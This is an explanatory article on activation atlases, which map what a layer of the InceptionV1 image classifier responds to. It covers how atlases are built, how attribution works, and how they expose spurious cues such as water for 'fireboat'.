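# Activation atlases and the discovery of exploitable correlations in image classifiers

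## How an image classifier works and how its inner layers are pictured

An activation atlas is a browsable map of what one layer inside an image classifier responds to. It consists of many small synthetic pictures, each representing a group of similar internal responses, with similar pictures placed near one another. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the technique in March 2019 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a joint project of Google and OpenAI. The maps also revealed that the classifier under study relied on some cues that had little to do with the objects it was labeling. The researchers could exploit this by hand, for example by pasting a picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, which changed the label to "great white shark". Other researchers have since found the same kind of fault with other methods.

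### ImageNet and InceptionV1

An image classifier takes in a photograph and puts out a label from a fixed list. The list used here comes from the part of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, that was used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers built it. They chose 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. They typed the name of each class into search engines, in English and several other languages, and paid online workers to confirm that the object was in each picture. The resulting training set has 1,281,167 photographs, each with exactly one label, even if it shows other things too. The labels are accurate (a check of 1,500 test images found five errors), but in the average class the object fills only 35.8% of the picture, and the rest shows its surroundings.

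Carter and colleagues mapped InceptionV1, which won the competition's classification task in 2014. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, called it GoogLeNet, and both names are still in use. Its top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses, was 6.7%. By 2017 the winning figure was 2.25%, and according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organizers then retired the classification contest. Interpretability researchers kept working on InceptionV1, which is the best-mapped network in this literature. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues write that they chose it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to a human viewer, and that they did not yet know why.

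InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, a stack of layers that each process the output of the one before. Its basic unit is the neuron, which calculates a single number, its activation, from one patch of the previous layer's output. The activation is high when the patch contains the pattern that the neuron detects. Carter (2019), in a blog post with the same title as the atlas article, gives the example of a neuron that responds to a dog's ear and another, in an earlier layer, that responds to a high-contrast vertical line. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's nearly seven million internal weights to make its labels match those on the training photographs as closely as possible. The neurons come to detect whichever patterns help with this, without anyone specifying them.

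"Convolutional" means that the network runs the same detectors at every position in the image. *Building Blocks* pictures a layer's output as a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two dimensions for the position in the image and a third for the detectors. The numbers along the third dimension at one position measure how strongly each detector responded there, and together they form an activation vector. Each layer therefore produces many activation vectors for a single photograph, one per position.

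The layers that matter here are nine blocks named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Szegedy and colleagues give their dimensions, and three of the nine are enough to show the pattern:

| Layer | Positions per photograph | Numbers in each activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 = 784 | 256 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 = 196 | 512 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 = 49 | 1,024 |

In later layers, the grid is coarser and each position draws on a larger part of the photograph. The vectors have more entries because there are more detectors. The detectors respond to edges in the early layers and to shapes and parts of objects in the later ones.

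After mixed5b the network averages the 49 vectors into one, and a final layer converts those 1,024 numbers into 1,000 raw scores, one for each class. Such a raw score is a logit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), suggest thinking of the logits as the evidence for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If z_c is the logit of class c, then

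p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. A class whose logit is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the probability. Since every logit appears in the denominator, the probability of a class can also rise when nothing has been added in its favour, simply because the evidence for its rivals has dropped.

### Spurious correlations

Training rewards correct labels, regardless of how the network arrives at them. People mostly photograph cows on grass, so grass is good evidence for "cow", and a network that detects grass will label many cow pictures correctly. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how recognition can fail in other settings, using three photographs of cows tagged by a commercial service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top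 five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third picture, also by the sea, the most specific animal tag was "mammal".

Grass is a spurious correlation here, meaning a cue that goes with a class in the training data but does not make an image belong to that class. Statisticians use the term more strictly, for a correlation with no causal link behind it, but machine-learning researchers mostly do not. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal criterion. In 126 papers, correlations were called spurious because they fail on new data, and in 104 because the cue is irrelevant to the task. Bell and Wang conclude that what counts as spurious depends on what the developer wanted. That seems right in this case, because grass does carry information about where cows are,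 and relying on it is a fault only because the developer wanted to detect cows.

It also makes the boundary with legitimate context harder to draw. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) defines core attributes as those that are always part of the object, and spurious ones as those that tend to appear alongside it without being part of it. This rule is easy to apply, but it counts every use of the background as spurious, and people use backgrounds too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, although missing surroundings affect their answers far less than a network's. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) offers a more workable criterion, treating a cue as harmful if it is enough on its own to trigger the class when no such object is in the picture. By this criterion, a network can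 legitimately use grass to help identify a blurred brown shape as a cow, but the grass is a harmful cue if it makes the network label an empty field "cow".

The same background can help a classifier or mislead it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on other backgrounds, using nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". Their classifiers needed the background to label about 35% of the images correctly. Yet for 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find a background that changed the label to the class of the photograph it came from, even though the object was still visible.

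Newer networks also use backgrounds to identify objects. Bersch, Tran and Roig tested 35 models of several designs in *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026). They removed the object from each photograph and had software fill in the hole. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, while random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. When the researchers pasted objects into new scenes, accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most closely related ones.

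A high test score is little evidence that a classifier recognizes an object rather than its usual background. Developers test a classifier on images it did not see in training, which guards against plain memorization. But the ImageNet organizers collected their test images in the same way as their training images, with the same kind of search query. A test set of cows collected this way has as much grass in it as the training set, so a grass detector will do nearly as well on it as a cow detector.

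Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of the problem. They trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons, in a dataset where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new drawings with the same placement. When the placement changed, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the locations and ignored the shapes. Testing it on more drawings with the original placement would not have revealed this.

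Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs from camera traps, automatic cameras that biologists leave in the wild to record passing animals. They tested it both at the locations used in training and at new locations in the same region, with the same species. It mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. Testing only at familiar locations would have missed the higher error rate. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, warns that such models still tend to learn features specific to the cameras as much as features of the animals.

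Researchers can build tests like these only for cues they already suspect, such as grass in the background, which is easy to think of. One way to find cues that nobody would guess is to examine what the network's inner layers respond to and look for something that does not belong.

### Picturing a layer's responses

An activation vector at mixed4c is 512 numbers without units, which are hard for a person to interpret. Feature visualization turns the vector into a picture by making an image that produces a chosen response inside the network. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* starts from random noise. A computer works out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would strengthen the chosen response, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained static that triggers a strong response but shows nothing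 recognizable. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image a little at random before each step, so that only patterns robust to such changes survive. The target can be a single neuron, a logit or a whole activation vector, though for vectors the atlas uses an adjusted formula to measure the strength of the response.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert prefer synthesizing images to collecting the photographs that excite a neuron most. Collecting photographs would be simpler, but synthesis separates what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. If the photographs that excite a neuron most all show cows on grass, it could be detecting either the cows or the grass, whereas an image built from noise should contain mainly the part that matters. However, synthesis usually yields one extreme example and can miss other things that the same neuron responds to. When the three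 added a term that forced their procedure to produce varied images, they found that one neuron in mixed4e responded to cats, foxes and cars. They took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong unit of study. A natural alternative is an activation vector, which records all the detectors at one position together.

*Building Blocks* applied this to whole photographs. The researchers fed one image through the network, took the activation vector at each position in a layer, made a picture for each vector and arranged the pictures in the same grid. For the layer mixed4c, this produces a 14-by-14 grid of 196 pictures. When the photograph shows a Labrador retriever, the cells where the ear is contain something like a floppy ear, and other cells contain something like a snout or fur. In one version, the size of each picture shows how strong the response was at that position.

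Such a grid explains only one photograph. The ImageNet training set has more than a million images, too many for anyone to compare their grids by eye, and would produce about 250 million activation vectors at mixed4c. Carter and colleagues liken examining grids individually to inspecting a forest one tree at a time. The limitation matters most for spurious cues. In the grid for a single cow photograph, a sound network should produce grassy pictures in the cells where there is grass, so these pictures don't show whether the grass counts towards "cow". That takes a separate calculation, called attribution, and many images are needed to tell whether grass regularly counts towards "cow".

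Karpathy had already produced a different kind of overall view. *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, a web page that Carter and colleagues date to 2014, lays out 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs on a plane. Karpathy recorded 4,096 activations for each photograph from a late layer of another convolutional network, then ran t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges long lists of numbers in two dimensions so that similar lists end up close together. No flat layout can preserve all the distances among lists that long, so on one version Karpathy drew bright red seams between neighbouring photographs whose lists were far apart.

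The layout covers a whole dataset at once, but it displays the photographs themselves. A viewer can see that the network treats two pictures as similar but has to guess why. Each photograph also has only one code, which mixes the network's responses to the object and to its surroundings. A cluster of photographs of cows at pasture would look the same on Karpathy's map whether the cows or the grass had made their codes similar.

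## Building an atlas from a million activations

An activation atlas is laid out like Karpathy's map, but it consists of synthetic pictures instead of photographs. Each point in the layout also stands for one position in a photograph rather than the whole photograph, so a patch of grass and the cow standing on it can end up far apart. Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong, Ludwig Schubert, Ian Johnson and Chris Olah published the method on 6 March 2019 as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* in *Distill*, an online journal known for its interactive diagrams. Carter, Armstrong and Johnson were at Google, and Schubert and Olah were at OpenAI. Johnson inspired the idea, and Carter ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the article.

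OpenAI announced the atlases as a move from individual neurons to what neurons represent together. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to letters. All of English can be written with 26 letters, but its words show more about what it can express. Activation vectors correspond to words because they are the combinations of neurons that real photographs produce.

To build an atlas, the researchers collect activation vectors from one layer, arrange them on a plane and divide the plane into a grid. They then average the vectors in each cell and synthesize a small picture, called an icon, for each average.

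### Collecting the vectors

Carter and colleagues ran a million random photographs from the ImageNet training set through InceptionV1 and kept one activation vector from a random position in each. At mixed4c, this is about 0.4% of the vectors that the whole training set would produce. They avoided positions at the edge of the picture because part of a detector's input patch there lies outside the photograph, and the network fills the gap with zeros.

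The researchers sampled from the training set to find out what the network had learned to recognize. A different collection of photographs would produce a different atlas, and they suggest making one to get an overview of an unfamiliar collection, much as a histogram summarizes a long list of numbers.

An atlas is limited to combinations of neuron activations that occur in the sample. Some combinations are missing because the network cannot produce them, and others because no photograph in the sample happened to produce them, but both leave the same gap in the atlas. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, tried to tell these cases apart for pairs of neurons in InceptionV1 by synthesizing images intended to excite the two neurons in every possible proportion. One pair in an early layer responds to stripes in opposite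 orientations. Photographs rarely excite both neurons, and it was very hard to synthesize images that did. There was no such difficulty with other pairs that tend not to respond together in photographs.

Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough for an atlas, so a million may be more than it needs. The smaller sample probably captures the general shape of the map, but it can miss rare cues. With 1,000 classes, a million vectors come to about 1,000 per class. Suppose a misleading cue appears in 5% of the photographs of one class and covers a tenth of the positions in each. About five of the class's 1,000 vectors will then come from the cue. In a sample of 100,000 vectors, the expected number is one half, so there will probably be none. The cue can still appear on the map if photographs of other classes contain something similar, since their vectors will land in the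 same place.

### From 512 dimensions to two

The vectors from mixed4c form a cloud of points in a space with 512 dimensions, one for each detector. As with Karpathy's map, flattening the cloud distorts some of the distances. In 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane at most three can, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Any flat layout of those 513 points must therefore put some pairs closer together than others.

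Carter and colleagues used UMAP, an algorithm that Leland McInnes and colleagues published in 2018, for their full atlases. UMAP first links each vector to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to the closer ones. It then places the vectors on a plane as points and moves them in many small steps. Linked points attract each other. Each point also repels others drawn at random, which keeps the layout from collapsing into a single clump.

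The researchers released a notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, with code that readers can run themselves. It links each vector to 20 neighbours and measures how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is the dot product of the vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical. Faint and strong responses to the same pattern therefore belong in the same place in an atlas.

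t-SNE, which Karpathy used, is the older of the two algorithms. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published it in 2008. It converts the distances between vectors into probabilities, such that a nearby vector is very likely to count as a neighbour and a distant one almost certain not to. It does the same for the points on the plane, using a different formula, and shifts the points until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible. The penalty for disagreement is large when two close neighbours end up far apart, and small when two unrelated points end up side by side.

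Both algorithms mostly preserve neighbourhoods, so two adjacent icons in an atlas usually stand for similar vectors. Long distances are much less informative. If the fruit on a map is twice as far from the water as from the people, the underlying vectors don't necessarily differ twice as much. Both methods also compensate for crowding, so a tight cluster of almost identical vectors can take up as much room as a loose and varied one. The horizontal and vertical directions have no meaning of their own.

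Carter and colleagues consider both algorithms reasonable choices, though they can produce different maps from the same vectors. They generally got better results with t-SNE for atlases of a single class, and they suspect this is because such atlases have far fewer vectors to arrange.

### Averaging and drawing

A million dots on a plane are still too many to interpret, and synthesizing a picture for each would take far too long, so the grid reduces them to a few hundred groups. *Simple Activation Atlas* uses 100,000 vectors and a grid of 20 by 20 cells, an average of 250 vectors per cell. The vectors are unevenly spread, and the code leaves a cell blank if it contains ten or fewer. This is why an atlas has an irregular outline and empty patches.

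The layout only determines which vectors are grouped into a cell. The code then averages the original 512 numbers of those vectors. With only three detectors, for example, a cell containing the vectors (6, 3, 0), (6, 0, 3) and (6, 0, 0) would have the average (6, 1, 1). The response that all three vectors share keeps its full strength, while each response found in only one of them shrinks to a third. Averaging 250 vectors shrinks such isolated responses much more, which produces clean icons but can also hide a feature that only a few of the vectors share.

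The last step is to synthesize an icon for each average. This is ordinary feature visualization except for the formula that scores the response. Let v be the average vector of the cell, and h the activation vector that the current image produces. The usual score is the dot product h·v. Carter and colleagues use

(h·v)^(n+1) / (|h| |v|)^n,

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. Since h·v divided by |h| |v| is the cosine of the angle between them, the score is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine. With n = 0 it is the plain dot product, and a larger n gives more weight to the angle.

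For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons and a cell's average is v = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The table compares the responses that three images produce.

| Response h | Dot product h·v | Cosine | Score with n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| (0, 10) | 40 | 0.8 | 16.4 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The first image produces exactly the average response. The second excites only the second neuron, but so strongly that it has the highest dot product. It would rank first under the usual score, and the icon would contain nothing of what the first neuron detects. Multiplying its dot product by the fourth power of 0.8, about 0.41, lowers its score well below the first image's.

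In the third row, the response has the right proportions but is so weak that the image might show hardly anything. Hamblin and colleagues, who use the same formula with the same power of 4, point out that using the cosine alone could produce images to which the neurons barely react, because the cosine ignores the size of the response.

The notebook, too, sets n to 4. It also keeps the cosine term at 0.1 or above, presumably so that the optimization can still make progress when the starting image is far off target. Each icon is 80 pixels wide and takes 512 rounds of adjustment. The finished icons go back into their places on the grid. In some versions of the atlas, an icon is larger if its cell contains more vectors.

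Carter and colleagues found that whitening the activations first can improve the icons. Some neurons in a layer respond much more strongly than others, and some tend to respond together, so the cloud of vectors is stretched in certain directions. Whitening removes the stretch. Suppose the typical response of one neuron is 10 and that of another is 1, and that they vary independently. In a cell whose average is (10, 2), the first neuron seems to matter five times as much as the second. Measured in units of each neuron's typical response, the average is (1, 2), so the first neuron is responding at its usual level and the second at twice its usual level. After whitening, the icon will mainly depict what the second neuron detects.

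The researchers wrote that they did not yet fully understand why whitening helps. One possible reason is that an unusual response reveals more about what is in the picture than a response that nearly every photograph produces. A better explanation would be reassuring, since whitening changes which features the icons emphasize and the researchers adopted it because the results looked better.

With this many adjustable parts, the procedure might produce attractive pictures whatever the network had learned. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, provide a check by applying the released code to much smaller networks, using a grid of 15 by 15 cells. When they mapped a network before training, with its weights still random, the vectors formed no clusters and the icons were uninterpretable. The only remaining structure was that images of similar colour tended to be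 near each other. They also made an atlas from the raw pixels of handwritten digits, without any network. The digits formed clusters, but these overlapped more than in a trained network, and the icons were harder to read. Readable icons therefore depend at least partly on what a network has learned.

The same experiments support the comparison with letters and words. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in the layer they mapped and the other with 2,048. Both labelled 99.0% of the test images correctly. In the wide network, pictures of single neurons did not look like digits at all, but the icons in its atlas did. These icons included distinct variants, such as 4s with a closed top and 7s with a bar through the stem, which the narrow network's atlas did not separate. In a wide network trained on small colour photographs, the atlas sorted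 cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. Neither network needed this information to choose the right label. An atlas can therefore show things a layer represents that do not affect the network's answers, so a strange icon is not in itself evidence of a fault.

### The map of mixed4c

Carter and colleagues describe the atlas for mixed4c, a layer about halfway through InceptionV1. Each cell is labeled with the class that its vectors are estimated to support most, though this estimate can be rather erratic this early in the network. The top left shows animal heads made up of eyes, noses and fur, which look more like mammals in general than like particular species. Different kinds of fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear further down, with legs and feet on various types of ground below them.

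Then the animals disappear and only the ground is left. Some of these cells have labels for places, such as "sandbar", and others for things usually found on the ground, such as "doormat" and "ant". The sand and rock shade into beaches and then into open water, above and below the surface.

The water cells are the most relevant to spurious correlations. Many are labeled with sea animals, such as "starfish" and "stingray", even though their icons show no animal. The map hardly separates lakes from oceans, and "hippopotamus" appears among the sea creatures. Carter and colleagues found it reassuring that the network identifies the sea in the same way for the class "seashore" as for "sea lion". But this also means that the surroundings count as evidence for the animal, as grass does for a cow. The labels do not show how strongly the surroundings count, or whether water alone would be enough to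 produce the label "stingray".

The opposite side of the map has many cells that resemble text, which help to identify menus, websites and book jackets. The cells above them show people. Hardly any ImageNet classes are types of person, but many of the photographs include people next to the labelled objects. The network learned to detect people without being explicitly trained to, because a person in the picture makes some object labels more likely. These cells support labels for things people use ("hammer", "flute"), clothes they wear ("bow tie") and sports they play ("basketball"). The people in the icons all have similar skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

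Round food, mostly fruit, lies between the people and the animal heads. The layout groups it by colour, with labels such as "lemon", "orange" and "fig". Carter's blog post on the atlases shows other areas of the map for leaves and plants and for buildings and bridges.

Within some of these areas, the icons change gradually in ways a person can describe. Along one path through the fruit, the number and size of the pieces change. Another path leads from a single person to a crowd, and a third from water across a beach to rocky cliffs. Among the plants, the foliage becomes more and more blurred. Carter and colleagues think the network might use the blur to judge size, since a close-up of an insect tends to have a blurrier background than a photograph of a monkey, but they did not test this. They also point out that they drew all these paths on the finished map, where a smooth line need not correspond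 to a smooth line in the original 512 dimensions.

### From textures to whole objects

Atlases of other layers show how the network builds up its categories. In mixed3b, an early layer, the areas that support "cabbage", for example, show greenish textures that could belong to many things. In mixed4c, the icons are recognizably leaves, though of no particular plant. By mixed5b, the last layer before the final classification, the leaves curl into round heads that most people would recognize as cabbage without being told the class.

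This is partly because each position in a later layer covers a larger area of the image. A small patch can contain the texture of a leaf but not the shape of the whole vegetable. Later layers also combine what earlier ones detect. In mixed4c, sand and water occupy separate areas of the map, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, some icons show sand and water together, as in a picture of a sandbar. Someone who wants to know what a class is made of will therefore often learn more from a middle layer, where the ingredients are still separate.

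The shape of the maps changes too. In mixed4a there is a vague area of mammal-like icons. One layer later, in mixed4b, animals and people have separated, and some fruit and other food has appeared between them. From mixed4c to mixed4e, the areas become more specialized and extend outwards like small peninsulas. Similarly, the curved edges in mixed4a give way to bowls and cups in mixed5b. Fabrics with similar textures are neighbours in mixed4b, while later layers have particular types of clothing. The text and pattern detectors of mixed4b seem to feed into mixed5a, where menus, crossword puzzles and rulers are distinct.

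Following a feature from one layer to the next is slow because the layout algorithm starts afresh for each layer. The same feature can be in one corner of the first map and the opposite corner of the second, and Carter and colleagues had no way to align the maps. They had the same problem when comparing networks, and said it is hard to learn anything from the atlases of two slightly different models. They therefore considered atlases inadequate for improving a model step by step. A developer who retrains a network to remove a fault cannot simply compare the old and new maps to see whether the fault is gone.

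### Other ways of grouping, and the software

Making an atlas takes several minutes to several hours, depending on factors such as the layer, the sample and the number of icons. That was manageable for a research team in 2019, and most of the choices in the procedure affect the quality of the atlas more than the time it takes to make.

The square grid is one of the more questionable choices because its lines can split a natural group of vectors or put two groups in the same cell. A clustering algorithm searches for the groups directly. The best known, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move. DBSCAN instead looks for regions where the vectors are densely packed and treats isolated vectors as noise. Each k-means centre lies near vectors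 that the network produces, while the average of a grid cell may not.

Carter and colleagues tried both, as well as a version of k-means that compares only directions. They found the resulting icons worse and harder to interpret than the grid's, which is surprising given the theoretical advantage. They call this a subjective judgement and report no measurements, so it doesn't show that grids are better in general. One clear practical benefit of the grid is that the software can zoom in by dividing the same layout into smaller cells, which keeps everything in place. Running k-means again with more centres would produce new groups with no fixed relation to the old ones.

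*TopoAct* (2019) sorts 300,000 activation vectors per layer into clusters and draws them as a graph, with clusters as nodes and lines showing the relations between them. For a selected cluster, the user can view an icon of the average, up to 15 icons made from individual vectors, and some of the photographs from which the vectors came. The user can therefore check whether the average is typical of the vectors behind it, which isn't possible in an ordinary atlas because it shows only the average.

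The atlas code relies on Lucid, a feature visualization library that Google released in March 2018 with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. At first, anyone could make an atlas without installing anything by opening the notebooks in Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser. This no longer works as intended because the code uses commands from the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Colab dropped support for that version in August 2022, according to its *Release notes*. Lucid's developers have since stopped working on it. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists the library as archived, with the last change in February 2023.

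Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid for PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, under the name Lucent, and Tom Lieberum developed it further. With a few lines of code, it can load InceptionV1 and draw a picture of one of the network's neurons. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent* page, the last change was in March 2025, though its developers still described it as "pre-alpha", a very early stage. The developers recreated several Lucid notebooks, including the one for activation grids, which explain a single photograph position by position. To make an atlas, a programmer would have to translate the scoring formula and the whitening from the old notebook. UMAP is available as a separate package, and the grid and the averages take only a few lines of ordinary Python.

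## Fireboat and streetcar: reading one class from the atlas

The class labels on the map of mixed4c come from attribution, a calculation that estimates how much an activation vector raises or lowers the logit of a class. Carter and colleagues also used attribution to find which parts of an atlas count towards a particular class. Their first example was "fireboat", the ImageNet class for boats that fight fires on ships and along the shore.

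### Attribution

Let h be the activation vector at one position in a photograph, and logit_c the logit of class c. The attribution of h to c is

h · ∇_h logit_c.

The second term is the gradient, which lists, for each detector, the rate at which the logit would rise if that detector responded slightly more strongly. The dot product multiplies each detector's response by its rate and adds up the results. Carter and colleagues took the formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, applied it to all 1,000 classes, and chose each cell's label by averaging the results over the cell's vectors.

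As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has only three detectors, for window panes, waves and facades. The rates for "fireboat" are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.2, and those for "streetcar" are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.5. At a position with a row of windows, the three detectors respond with (4, 0, 1). The attribution to "fireboat" is 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.6 + 1 × (−0.2) = 1.8. The table adds two more positions.

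| What is at the position | Responses (panes, waves, facades) | Attribution to "fireboat" | Attribution to "streetcar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | (4, 0, 1) | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Water | (0, 5, 0) | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Buildings | (1, 0, 4) | −0.3 | 2.8 |

The windows support both classes, but they support "streetcar" more strongly. If the photograph also contains the water, the totals are 4.8 for "fireboat" and 1.7 for "streetcar". If it contains the buildings instead of the water, the totals are 1.5 for "fireboat" and 6.5 for "streetcar".

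Attribution measures the effect on one class's logit, but the final probabilities depend on the differences between logits. The windows raise the "fireboat" logit by 1.8 and the "streetcar" logit by 3.7, which multiplies the odds of "fireboat" against "streetcar" by exp(−1.9), or about 0.15. A vector can therefore raise a class's logit and still make that class less likely to be the top prediction.

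### Exact in the last layer, approximate before it

At mixed5b, the formula is exact. The network averages the 49 vectors h_1 to h_49 and takes a weighted sum of the result, so

logit_c = b_c + (1/49) Σ_i w_c · h_i,

where w_c is a fixed list of weights for class c and b_c is a constant. The gradient at every position is w_c/49, whatever the photograph shows. The 49 attributions and the constant add up to the logit, and replacing one of the vectors with zeros would lower the logit by exactly that vector's attribution.

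The three blocks after mixed4d are nonlinear. A detector outputs zero when its input is below a threshold, and max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring responses. A vector's effect therefore depends on what else is in the photograph, and the gradient is reliable only for small changes. Carter and colleagues still used the gradient as a linear approximation, but they smoothed it. The true gradient of max pooling gives all the credit to the largest response, which makes the attributions noisy, so their version divides the credit among the competing responses in proportion to their size.

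A linear approximation can go badly wrong when a score has levelled off. The Unofficial Google Data Science post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) explains this with the function min(x, 5). At x = 8 the function equals 5, and all of that is due to x. But increasing x slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, and an attribution based on it is also zero.

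In the post's real example, a network with the same design as InceptionV1 correctly labels a photograph of a fireboat with a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying every pixel by its gradient and adding up the results accounts for only 0.000046 of this. When the researchers gradually brightened the photograph from black, the probability levelled off once the photograph reached about a fifth of full brightness.

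That calculation used pixels and probabilities, and a probability has to level off as it approaches 1. However, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found that this network's logits and hidden-layer responses level off too. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradients over a series of versions of the photograph, from black to full brightness. The attributions then add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the black image's score.

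Carter and colleagues kept the simpler formula. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had defended it by saying that attribution from hidden layers to the output is much more consistent than attribution to pixels, but this claim came from the researchers' experience, not a measurement. At mixed4d, it seems safer to use attributions to choose which cues to test than to judge how strong those cues are.

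Averaging over a cell loses more information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that windows add 4 to the "fireboat" logit in harbour photographs and nothing in street photographs. If a cell contains equal numbers of both, its average attribution is 2, which is wrong for every photograph in it. This cannot happen at mixed5b, where the gradient is the same for all photographs. In early layers it happens so much that the averages are close to zero and the top classes are fairly arbitrary, because a simple texture is little evidence of the class without its surroundings.

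### Windows, crane and water

To see one class in the atlas, Carter and colleagues left every icon in its place and made it more or less transparent according to its attribution to "fireboat". Icons that contribute a lot stay clearly visible, and those that contribute little disappear. (In an atlas made for one class alone, the other vectors are left out altogether and the rest get a new layout.)

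Icons that count against the class also disappear. In the invented example, the "fireboat" map would not show buildings, although they help rule that class out. Readers can explore negative attributions in the article's interactive version, but the discussion doesn't cover them.

The researchers started with mixed5b, where they expected the icons to match the final classes closely. When they applied the same filter to mixed4d, the visible icons instead formed separate clusters that looked like parts of a fireboat scene, which the article summarizes as "Windows + crane + water". This is shorthand, because the map doesn't show whether the network needs all three or how it combines them.

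The windows cluster strongly supports "fireboat", but it supports "streetcar" even more. Carter and colleagues therefore filtered the same map by "streetcar" and compared the three areas from the "fireboat" map with a fourth that matters a lot for streetcars. Windows support both classes, while water supports "fireboat" and buildings support "streetcar". Example photographs from ImageNet fit this, and the researchers concluded that the background is an easy way to tell the two classes apart. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked these examples, so the pair does not show how many of the 1,000 classes the network separates this way.

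### Is water a fault or fair context?

Fireboats are nearly always on water, so water is good evidence for one. A person unsure whether a distant row of windows belonged to a boat or a streetcar would look for water too. By the criterion of *Spurious Features Everywhere*, water would be a harmful cue only if it produced the label "fireboat" on its own. A photograph of a streetcar on a waterfront would be a good test, because the windows would already count somewhat towards "fireboat". Carter and colleagues report no test of this pair. Their map is evidence that water raises the "fireboat" logit, but not that the increase is enough to change a label.

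There is better evidence of a fault involving the jets of water that fireboats spray. *Spurious Features Everywhere*, which looked for misleading cues across all of ImageNet, found that jets are more common in the training photographs of "fireboat" than in those of "fountain". As a result, classifiers labeled many fountains with a jet as "fireboat". This is hard to defend as fair use of context, because the fountain was in full view.

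The photograph on the Google blog provides similar evidence. The probability rose mainly while the image was still dark, when the most important pixels were those of the boat and its jet of water. The area around the boat became important only later, after most of this rise. This is a single photograph, but it suggests that the jet may matter more to this kind of network than the water the boat floats on.

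### Swapping the background

The most direct way to measure how much a classifier relies on the background is to change the background and keep the object. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues did this by pasting objects from ImageNet onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which could also affect the classifier, so they made two sets of images. One set placed each object on a background from another photograph of the same class, and the other used a background from a random class. Both sets have the same pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the class of the background.

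For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, accuracy was 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones. The wrong kind of background accounts for only 6 of the 20 points lost, because accuracy had already fallen by about 14 points with backgrounds from the same class. The difference between same-class and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the experiment's nine broad classes.

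Some backgrounds are much more misleading than these averages suggest. When objects other than insects were placed on the most misleading background from an insect photograph, one classifier labeled 52% of them "insect." Xiao and colleagues reduced the problem by training on images with random backgrounds, which raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 percentage points. But the retrained network did worse on ordinary photographs, where the background had been useful.

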